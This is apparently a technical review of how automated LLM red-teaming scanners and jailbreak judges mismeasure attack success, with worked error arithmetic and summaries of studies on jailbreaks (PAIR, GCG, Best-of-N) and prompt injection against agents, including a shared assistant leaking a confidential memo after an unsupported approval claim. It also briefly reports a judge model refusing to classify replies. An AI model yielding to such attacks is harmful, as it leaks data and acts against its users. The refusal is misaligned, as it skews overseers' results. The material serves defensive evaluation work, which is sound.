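On GPT-4o, garak reported success for 55% of its jailbreak prompts, and PyRIT for 9% of its single-message attacks. Garak mostly replayed prompts written in advance, while PyRIT had a language model write its attacks during the test. CyberSecEval also used fixed prompts and reported success rates between 45% and 51% on all four models. At face value, prewritten prompts worked better than attacks generated during the test.

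Giskard's jailbreak prompts were also fixed, but they succeeded 18% of the time or less on three of the four models. The choice of prompts probably matters more than whether they are fixed. Garak's set includes jailbreaks that researchers collected from the internet, where people tend to share the ones that worked. PyRIT's attacker had to generate its own. On three of the four models, it succeeded more often in multi-turn conversations than with single messages.

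The detectors also used different criteria for a successful attack. For some role-play prompts, garak checks whether the reply contains the name of the character the model was told to play, while PyRIT's judge checks whether the attack reached its goal. If the model plays the character but says something harmless, garak can record a success where PyRIT's judge would not.

Detector errors alone probably don't explain the gap between garak's and PyRIT's jailbreak rates. If every error in garak's scoring on GPT-4o were a false positive and every error in PyRIT's were a false negative, garak's rate would fall from 55% to 38% and PyRIT's would rise from 9% to 18%, which still leaves garak well ahead. Garak also stays ahead on Command R and Llama 3, but on Mistral Small the two ranges overlap. This calculation relies on a narrow sample, because the labels for garak's jailbreak category came from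 120 prompts in just one of the category's several probes. The evidence favours a real difference in the replies the prompts elicited, though a looser definition of success may account for much of it. Settling the matter would require running every scanner's detectors on the same replies.

### Reading the margins of error

Brokman and colleagues use "margin of error" to mean how often a scanner's verdict disagreed with their own labels, not the usual chance variation in a sample. The largest is 26.4%, for garak's context-and-continuation probes on Command R. They equate this worst case with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, so the share of real failures that garak missed was higher than 26.4%. They give no formula for the margin, but the two numbers would fit together if about 71% of the labelled replies were successful attacks and the detector missed 37% of those (0.71 ×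 0.37 ≈ 0.26).

Some of the error margins in the table are too small to be percentages. The table gives 0.05% for garak's gradient-based attacks on Mistral Small, but a single error at that rate would require at least 2,000 labelled replies. Brokman and colleagues labelled 60 prompts for that category and 1,045 replies in the whole study. The entries are probably fractions, so 0.05% should read 5%, or three errors in 60. On that reading, garak's margins for gradient-based attacks would range from 5% to 20%, and the error rate of PyRIT's judge in conversations with Command R would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

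Brokman and colleagues also left out ambiguous replies. This made their labels more reliable, but a scanner in real use has to classify those replies too, and it probably makes more mistakes on them than on clear ones.

Their worked examples show how the mistakes happen. In one, a model playing a character without morals announced that it was willing to produce unethical content. Giskard's detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and passed the reply. In another, garak expected a character's name followed by a colon. The model used the name without the colon, and garak recorded no success. (The rest of that reply was about being cautious and safe, so garak missed a model playing along with the prompt, and nobody was much worse off.)

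The scanners' judges missed some successful attacks and flagged some harmless replies. One PyRIT attack asked the target model for two answers to the same question, one normal and one unrestricted. The model refused in the first and gave the advice in the second. PyRIT's judge noticed the advice but ruled that the attack had failed because the reply contained a refusal. Giskard's judge failed a model that had declined to explain how to hack a school's computers. Giskard had generated its own requirements for a good answer, and the refusal didn't meet one of them, which was to give users a way to report problems. Four of the study's five examples are false negatives, but Brokman and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show that scanners miss more failures than they falsely report.

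### The same replies, scored twice

Two years later, some of the same group tested garak's detectors more directly in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). By their count, 82% of the detectors still followed fixed rules. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and collected 23,000 replies. They scored every reply with garak's own detectors and again with a judge built on Grok 4.1, so any difference in the attack success rate had to come from the scoring.

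The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. Disagreement was highest in "misleading", a category of false claims, at 97%, and lowest in "continuation", at 1.3%.

To find out which side was wrong, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's detectors 72% of the time and with the Grok judge 89% of the time. The comparison may favour the judge somewhat, since two language models with similar instructions can make the same mistakes. But GPT-5.2 also agreed with a human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 replies.

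Agreement with the verifier varied widely between categories. For a category that asks models to repeat test strings for spam and virus filters, garak's simple detectors matched the verifier every time. They also did better than the judge at spotting memorised text, agreeing with the verifier 88% of the time compared with the judge's 79%. But they matched it only 20.7% of the time for requests to write malware, and 2% for misleading claims. A coin flip would match about half the time, so the 2% figure suggests that garak's detector and the verifier were applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

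These results cast some doubt on the worst case in the 2024 comparison, the 26.4% margin for garak's context-and-continuation category. Brokman and colleagues based that margin on 90 labelled prompts, drawn from the misleading probe and one other. If the misleading detector was already this inaccurate in 2024, the margin may reflect that one probe more than the 2,852 prompts in the category. For jailbreaks, the 2024 error estimate may have been too low. Garak's detectors matched the verifier on 65.7% of replies to the best-known family of role-play jailbreaks, so they were wrong about twice as often as Brokman and colleagues had estimated. Errors that common could explain nearly all of the gap between garak and PyRIT on GPT-4o, although the later test used newer models and a newer version of garak.

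Repairing the worst detectors is cheap. Erez and colleagues raised agreement from 72% to 81.9%, for an extra 15 cents per scan, by using the Grok judge in the few categories where it helped most. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories switched over, then fell slightly because garak's own detectors did as well or better in the remaining categories. Switching every category cost $5.25, on top of roughly $14 for the scan itself.

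### Sweeps that separate models

A scanner with imperfect detectors can still show that one model is weaker than another if the difference is too large for detector errors to explain. One example is a September 2026 sweep by Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and other clients. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models. People wrote the single-message prompts to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge counted a reply as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

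An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the 1,849 prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. The sampling error on the 44% figure is only about two percentage points.

The judge also cannot have been flagging refusals at random. The two best models scored below 1%, which would have been impossible if it had wrongly flagged even 5% of their refusals. It may have been too strict with answers that are useful to both attackers and defenders, which would inflate the rates of permissive models because they give more such answers. But nearly two thirds of the open model's recorded violations would have to be errors to bring its rate down to 16%, so the ranking is probably right even if the exact rates are wrong.

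The low scores are harder to interpret because the sweep's violation rate leaves out refusals. A model that refused every question about computer security would score zero and be useless to the developers and defenders who ask most of them. In their wider testing, Oathout and colleagues count such refusals as failures, and they also consider what the user asked for and how much closer the reply brought that user to causing harm. The sweep's rate also comes from single messages, so it can't show how the two best models would hold up against someone who keeps trying. Scale recommends testing models as coding agents as well.

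Sweeps can also compare defences on one model. Brokman and colleagues used garak's context-and-continuation attacks on GPT-3.5 with increasing protection from Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a program that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The unprotected model withstood 76.1% of attacks. Adding protective instructions raised this to 81.2%, a mechanism for refusing unwanted topics raised it to 92.6%, and checks on inputs and outputs raised it to 95.4%. Most of the improvement is probably real because the prompts and detectors stayed the same, but some could come from the filter's standard refusals, which detectors recognise more easily than a model's own wording.

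*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with models that don't. It uses 35 garak probes with three replies each, and garak scores the replies. If one kind of model refuses in longer or less familiar language, keyword-based detectors may misjudge its refusals more often, which would look like a difference in safety.

### Checking what happened instead of what the model wrote

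Testers of agents can sometimes check whether an attack succeeded without judging text. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated red-teaming tools on ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. Each of the 46 scenarios had a rule the agent must follow and an attacker trying to make the agent break it. A separate program determined success from the application's records, not from the tool's own assessment. If the goal was to leak a customer's orders by email, for example, the program searched outgoing mail for the customer's data.

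The tools were PyRIT, Promptfoo, and the newer Dreadnode and DeepTeam. Each tried every scenario three times, sending up to ten messages if it could talk to the agent and otherwise planting a single text. GPT models wrote the attacks because some newer models may refuse to. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, both small and now fairly old. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 25.4% of their runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0%.

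These rates are so close that the choice of tool seems to matter little, and the tools broke mostly the same scenarios. Of the 46 scenarios, 18 broke under at least one tool: 12 under all four, two under two tools, and four under only one. In each of those last four, the tool succeeded in only one of its three attempts, so luck could explain why the others failed. If every tool had a 10% chance per attempt, each would break a given scenario within three attempts 27% of the time, and exactly one of the four would break it 42% of the time.

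A few failed attempts by a scanner don't show that a system is safe from that scanner. In one scenario, a company's shared assistant could contact a private agent that held a confidential memo, and the attacker, an ordinary employee, wanted the memo's contents. Promptfoo failed in all three of its counted attempts but succeeded in a separate run that Zhou and colleagues describe as a case study. In that run, the assistant refused at first, then accepted the attacker's unsupported claim to have a manager's approval, fetched the memo's figures and posted them to the group.

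Checking records also avoids some false positives. In a banking scenario, a planted note got the assistant to choose the attacker as the recipient of a payment, but the assistant then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended there. A judge reading the conversation might well have called this a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues counted only completed payments and recorded none. Their rule is strict, since a hurried user might have confirmed the payment, but it is clear what the count measures.

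No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for banking, home automation and computer cluster management. Either the agents resisted the attacks or the attacks were too weak, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result does not show that an agent is secure.

### The weaknesses nobody counted

Labelling replies by hand reveals failures that a scanner triggered but didn't flag, but not those it never triggered. Suppose a chatbot has 20 weaknesses, a scanner's prompts trigger eight of them, and its detectors flag six. An auditor who reads every reply will find the two that the detectors missed and report that the detectors caught 75% of failures. The scanner found only 30% of the weaknesses, but the auditor can't calculate this without a list of all 20.

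Neither Brokman and colleagues nor Erez and colleagues had a list of the weaknesses in their models. Their error rates measure only the detectors, so a scanner with perfect detectors and poor prompts would pass both audits. The Scale sweep has the same limit, because the two models with violation rates under 1% may have weaknesses that none of the 1,849 prompts tested.

Comparing several tools on one target partly shows how much each one misses. The four tools in the GreyZone test broke 18 scenarios between them, so at least 18 were breakable. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15, which is at most 83% of the breakable scenarios. Promptfoo broke at most 78% and DeepTeam at most 67%. These shares would be lower if any of the other 28 scenarios are also breakable.

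Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. If two independent catches of 15 fish have 13 in common, the lake holds about 15 × 15 / 13, or 17 fish. PyRIT and Dreadnode broke 13 of the same scenarios, so the same formula gives about 17 breakable scenarios, fewer than the 18 that the four tools broke. The formula assumes that the catches are independent, but both tools used GPT models to write attacks and tended to succeed on the same easy scenarios. Agreement between tools this similar is weak evidence that they have found everything.

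Another approach is to take the list of things to test from somewhere other than the scanner. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take it from the model itself. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts, each with a short description. For each concept they calculate how strongly a benchmark's questions activate it and how well the model does on those questions:

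score for a concept = Σ (result on question i × activation on question i) / Σ (activation on question i).

If a concept has an activation of 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, its score is 0.2, which suggests a weakness. If no question activates a concept, that suggests a gap in the benchmark. Using Llama 3.1 8B and ten common benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the benchmarks covered. One of the least covered concepts was keeping professional boundaries during role-play, a situation many jailbreaks exploit.

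They also compared the method with garak, but could do so for only 11 of garak's 33 probe categories. Garak tries to provoke bad behaviour, while the concept scores need ordinary questions with known answers. The method can therefore show that a set of tests neglects a subject, but not that an attacker could exploit the gap. It also can't find gaps in concepts that the autoencoder hasn't identified.

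The lack of a complete list also matters outside research. Nvidia describes garak as a highest-priority assessment of its models before release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave Nvidia 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. Garak collects known kinds of weakness, even when outside contributors supply them, while the reviewers wanted qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered.

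A tester can measure how much a scanner misses by planting weaknesses in a target and counting how many the scanner finds. *SkillSecurer* (2026) does this for agent skills, which are files of instructions that give an agent a new ability. It plants prompt injections in these files and gives the same files to scanners from Cisco, Nvidia and Tencent. These scanners inspect files and don't send prompts to a model, but the method would also work for scanners that do. A scan that crashes counts as a miss. The comparison separates flagging a file from identifying the planted injection, since a scanner may flag the file because of something harmless in it. Planted weaknesses are ones that somebody has already thought of, so a scanner may find most of them and still miss the kind that a new attacker would use.

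## How often detectors are wrong, and what that does to the numbers

Suppose a sweep collects 10,000 replies, of which 100 (1%) are real failures. The detector catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies, so it flags 90 real failures and 495 harmless replies, 585 in all. Its precision is only 15%, and the scanner reports a failure rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%.

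The detector does badly here, even though most people would call it good. Harmless replies outnumber failures by 99 to one, so a small error rate on harmless replies produces more flags than the failures do. The table applies the same detector to 10,000 replies at other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
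| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 5.85% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 47.5% |

A developer who cut the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would see the reported rate fall only from 5.85% to 5.1%, and might conclude that the work had achieved little. When failures are common, the reported rate is too low instead. With these error rates, false alarms and missed failures cancel out when the true rate is one in three.

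*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for estimates of how much content breaks a policy. Missed cases lower the estimate by the same proportion whatever the true rate. False positives raise it by roughly f/θ times the true rate θ, where f is the false positive rate. When f is 5%, they add about five times the true rate if θ is 1%, and about fifty times if θ is 0.1%.

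False positives grow in proportion to the number of replies, so a larger sweep doesn't solve this. With 100,000 replies, the detector in the example would flag 5,850, of which 4,950 would be harmless. The margin for chance variation would shrink from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.15, so the reported failure rate would look more precise but still be almost six times too high. If a single flag counts as success, false positives also accumulate over repeated tries. With a 5% false positive rate per reply, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 92% of goals after fifty independent tries.

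A judge can also have high precision because many of the replies checked were harmful. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies, and the judge's precision against their labels was 94.4%. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but it calculates both as shares of all 270 replies (10 and 26 errors). The precision implies that about 195 of the replies were harmful and 75 were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. At these error rates, its precision would be about 6% in a sweep where 1% of replies were harmful.

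### When people checked a judge's flags

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 replies that a judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four openly available models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B) responding to 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set.

Schwinn and colleagues sent some of the requests directly and used four attack methods for the others. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request after each failure. GCG adds a string of characters computed from the target's internals, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to choose the string. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this test, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

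The labellers scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Schwinn and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The scores measured whether the model was trying to comply, so a reply whose instructions would not work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and used a labelling company for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the company's assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

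Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged, people judged 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so they rejected nearly four in five of its flags. The paper swaps the two percentages. But it also states that the number of replies falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which means that scores 3 to 5 can make up at most 60% of the total, not 78%.

Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The 22% applies only to this mix of models and attacks, and StrongREJECT's precision could be quite different in another sweep.

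Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled replies. Half of the replies were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives both 53% and 57% as the judges' average accuracy, which varied with the combination of attack and model. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

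Changing the score at which a judge flags a reply would not have helped much. A standard test measures how often a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. On Llama's replies, JailJudge did so 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, compared with 50% by chance.

These cases were unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every reply, which left out most of the plain refusals that fill an ordinary sweep and that almost any detector recognises. If one reply in twenty is this hard, a judge that gets half of those right and all the others right is 97.5% accurate overall. The coin-flip result shows that these judges are poor at checking another judge's flags, not that they get half of all replies wrong. But the flagged replies matter most for an attack success rate, because they are the ones a scanner counts.

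Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 25% falls to 22.5%, while one with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 60% falls only to 36%. Best-of-N is especially prone to this problem because it gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake and then keeps the highest-scoring reply. A deep search can therefore inflate its results if the same judge guides the search and counts the successes.

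Multiplying by precision is a rough correction because it leaves out real failures that the judge missed and treats each request as if it had only one flagged reply. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, five flagged replies to the same request give about a 70% chance that at least one is a real failure. The true chance is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request is likely to wrongly flag the next.

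Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. For several requests in the study, the four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Erez and colleagues, who rescored garak's replies, found that a majority vote of three judges matched their verifier on 88.1% of replies, while the best judge alone matched it on 89.3%.

### Two equally safe systems, two different scores

A tester who only wants to know which of two systems is safer might hope that the detector's errors will cancel out. They do if the detector makes the same errors on both systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it doesn't. For one try per goal, the success rate a tester should expect to see is

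expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate of the attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In the opening example, TPR = 0.90, FPR = 0.05 and α = 0.01, so the expected share of all replies flagged is 0.0585.

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail half the time, and a detector that is 80% accurate on each. The first system receives an average score of 60% and the second 46%. This can happen if the detector catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. Both pairs of rates give 80% accuracy, so a tester who knows only the overall accuracy can't tell that the 14-point gap comes from the detector.

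The systems are invented, but detectors do treat real models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of declining for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), changes that didn't affect the safety of the replies, such as a different style, raised a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. For a model that really fails half the time, an increase that large would lower the reported failure rate by 12 points. A developer could cause this by accident by training a model to write differently.

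Some attacks confuse the target with strings of meaningless characters, and the target may then produce rambling, invented text that a judge misclassifies as compliance. One attack can therefore score higher than another because its replies are harder to classify.

### Different numbers of tries, and requests that break no rule

Even a perfect detector can't make a comparison fair if the attacks had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG. The study's own method collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words, and used a scoring model to choose the best. GCG took 500 steps to build a string of characters, but then got only one reply from the target model.

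The comparison was therefore between a best-of-392 rate and a single-try rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The rates of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings that GCG produced along the way.

They also tested Llama 2 themselves, sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 tries can turn a small chance into a large one. Most of the increase that had been credited to the settings came from repeated tries.

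Repetition may also explain some of the success of sophisticated jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With 50 replies per request at a very random setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88% with about the same number of tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two judges were not identical. False positives could also account for much of the 83%, since a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of replies would flag 78% of requests at least once in 50 tries. They would inflate the jailbreaks' scores as well.

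Some test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Some models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests in certain categories with no jailbreak. The adult-content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

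A detector can correctly report that a model explained a subscription fee, and the scanner will still count the reply as a failure of the model. Better detectors can't fix this, because the error is in the list of requests. A scanner with 200 categories has many such lists, so a team that wants to trust the results has to read at least some of the prompts and compare them with its own rules.

### When a crude detector still gets the order right

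Despite these errors, a simple keyword rule can rank models much as an LLM judge does. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored replies from 79 models to 493 requests in two ways. The keyword rule counted a reply as a successful attack if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the reply gave substantive help.

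The average success rate was 51.3% by keywords and 22.6% by the judge, but the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The keyword rule gave almost every model a higher rate than the judge did, since the average gap between the two rates, ignoring direction, was 28.8 points, nearly the same as the 28.7-point difference between the averages.

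The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues explains how the order can survive such a large error. It can be rewritten as

expected rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If a detector's true positive rate and false positive rate are the same for every model, the failure rate it reports rises linearly with the actual failure rate. The detector then ranks the models correctly on average, even if it is very inaccurate, as long as it flags real failures more often than harmless replies. Helm and colleagues sent every model the same requests, which probably kept the keyword rule's errors fairly similar across models.

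If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means that the two detectors rank about one pair of models in six in opposite orders, mostly pairs with similar scores. Helm and colleagues compared the detectors with each other and not with human labels, so the 0.87 measures only agreement, and both detectors could make the same mistakes. The correlation is good evidence that a broad automated scan can separate very weak models from very strong ones, but it is not a reliable basis for choosing between two models a few points apart.

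*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared nine detectors with human judgment. Three annotators labelled each reply without seeing the detectors' verdicts, and the majority judged 45.8% of the replies to be successful jailbreaks. The table shows five of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of jailbreaks caught and the share of harmless replies passed. The last two columns are worked back from the paper's percentages, which fit a set of 120 replies, 55 of them jailbreaks and 65 not.

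| Detector | Replies flagged | Balanced accuracy | Jailbreaks caught (of 55) | Harmless replies flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 43.3% | 0.922 | 49 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 0.921 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's strict scale | 34.2% | 0.822 | 38 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 0.729 | 54 | 34 |
| Refusal keywords | 79.2% | 0.642 | 52 | 43 |

The keyword rule caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged two thirds of the harmless replies, because a model can fail to help without using any of the listed phrases. With those error rates, two models with true failure rates of 10% and 50% would have measured rates of about 69% and 80%. They would still rank in the right order, but the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 11, and the tester would need many more replies to tell similar models apart.

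Judges based on language models were not all better than classifiers. GPT-4 with PAIR's scale counted only replies with the top rating of 10, so it missed 17 jailbreaks, while the HarmBench classifier missed seven. Claude Opus 5 refused to classify a substantial part of the sample because of its content. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh counted those cases as unsuccessful attacks, so the jailbreak rate measured with Claude Opus 5 as the judge was only 5%. A scanner that counts refusals this way without reporting it will make its target look safer whenever the judge refuses to classify a reply.

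The HarmBench classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on this set, but it scored between 45% and 58% on the replies to direct requests in the test by Schwinn and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the tests used different target models and selected replies differently. Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that another judge had labelled harmful, rightly or wrongly, while this set had no such restriction. A detector's published accuracy is therefore useful only for replies that resemble the ones it was tested on.

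### What better numbers cost

The easiest remedy is to read a random sample of the flagged replies. In the opening example, checking 100 of the 585 flags would give a precision of about 15%, give or take seven points. At two minutes per reply, this would take a little over three hours and show that 5.85% was far too high. Multiplying the reported rate by the precision gives 0.9%, close to the true 1%. The difference comes from the ten failures that the detector missed.

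Those ten are much harder to find because they are among 9,415 unflagged replies. A tester who read 300 of these at random would have only about a 27% chance of finding even one. If the tester found none, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be failures by the 3/n rule. That would be about 94 missed failures, more than the detector caught. For this reason, testers often check only the flagged replies, so their corrected rates leave out the failures the detector missed.

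Sometimes the detector misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that carry out transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one case it reported a failure rate of zero. No formula can turn that zero into an estimate of the true rate, because a judge that detects nothing reports zero whether or not the agent is safe. A team with that result needs people to read some of the conversations.

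People don't always agree on whether an attack succeeded either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o matched them on 103 of the other 132. The sample included many replies chosen because automatic judges disagreed on them, so the ambiguous share would be lower in an ordinary sweep. A report should still state how it counts partial answers, since a different rule could change the success rate even without any labelling errors.

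A tester who knows both error rates can solve the expected-rate formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the result to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the opening example this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate. But the tester has to estimate the error rates from labelled replies, and when failures are rare, small mistakes in those estimates change the result a lot. If the tester put the false positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would fall below zero. Measuring a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled harmless replies.

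*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The correction therefore helps least with weak judges, whose results need it most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate, and a method for choosing which kinds of reply to label so that the same amount of labeling gives a narrower interval.

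Testers can reuse one set of labels for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them, and the Claude 2.1 case shows that this isn't safe to assume. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and each jailbreak method. With four models, five attacks and 100 labels for each combination, that takes 2,000 labels. Erez and colleagues suggest that errors depend mainly on the type of attack, because the margins in their test were the same for all three models. But the margins would have matched automatically if they calculated one agreement rate per attack and applied it to every model.

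*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports its detector's errors for each model. Compared with 600 human labels, the detector had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. The paper calls a jailbreak universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons. If the detector missed 23.6% of harmful replies everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, which readers can work out only because the error rates are public.

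Published figures can mislead readers who overlook how common failures were in the test. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* guide rates detectors by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, and calls anything above 0.8 excellent. Its sample record shows a detector with an F1 of 0.85, a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%, which correctly passes 75% of harmless replies. For those figures to be consistent, about half of the replies in the test would have to be failures. In a sweep where 1% of replies are failures, the same detector's precision would fall from 80% to 3.5%. A team applying garak's figures to its own sweep is therefore safer using the share of harmless replies passed than the precision.

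Another option is to test only what detectors judge well. Schwinn and colleagues raised the average accuracy of their four judges to 70% by keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that the judges handled best. The results are more reliable, but the test is narrower and may leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

For agents, a program can sometimes check what happened, as in the GreyZone test, where Zhou and colleagues searched outgoing mail for leaked data. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, combines the two approaches. A program first finds the violations it can verify, and a judge reviews the remaining runs. If m is the share of runs with a verified violation and q is the share of the rest that the judge flags, the combined estimate is

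m + (1 − m) × q.

Suppose the program verifies violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the remaining runs, for a combined estimate of 28%. If the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the judge's 20% to 12.5% and the total to about 21%. The 10% is a minimum regardless of the judge's errors. *ScopeBench* reports the minimum and the uncorrected estimate as its main results, and uses the corrected figure only to show how much the judge's errors might change the estimate.

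Somebody has to write such a check for every scenario, and it works only if a violation leaves a trace a program can recognise, such as a sent email, a changed file or a completed payment. A program can confirm that an agent paid the wrong person, but not that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, so sweeps of chatbots will continue to depend on detectors that read text.

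## Experiments that set fixed probes, wide searches and deep searches against each other

Agents are a good subject for comparing search methods because programs can check what agents do. The main experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing banking, office, travel and Slack tasks for a user. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. The attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and a program checks the outcome.

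### What a fixed prompt misses

Defences that hold against fixed prompts often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study cited by Damianakis and Psounis, most of twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers, although most were first published with reported failure rates near zero. Adaptation doesn't always help, though. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases.

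Damianakis and Psounis compared a fixed attack with a search run by their own attack program, AutoPI. Their first target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. AgentDojo's ready-made attack template presents the attacker's goal as an important note that the agent should deal with before continuing. Used once per scenario, the template succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. AutoPI then had a model rewrite the template up to 600 times per scenario, while a judge explained why each attempt had failed, and this succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios.

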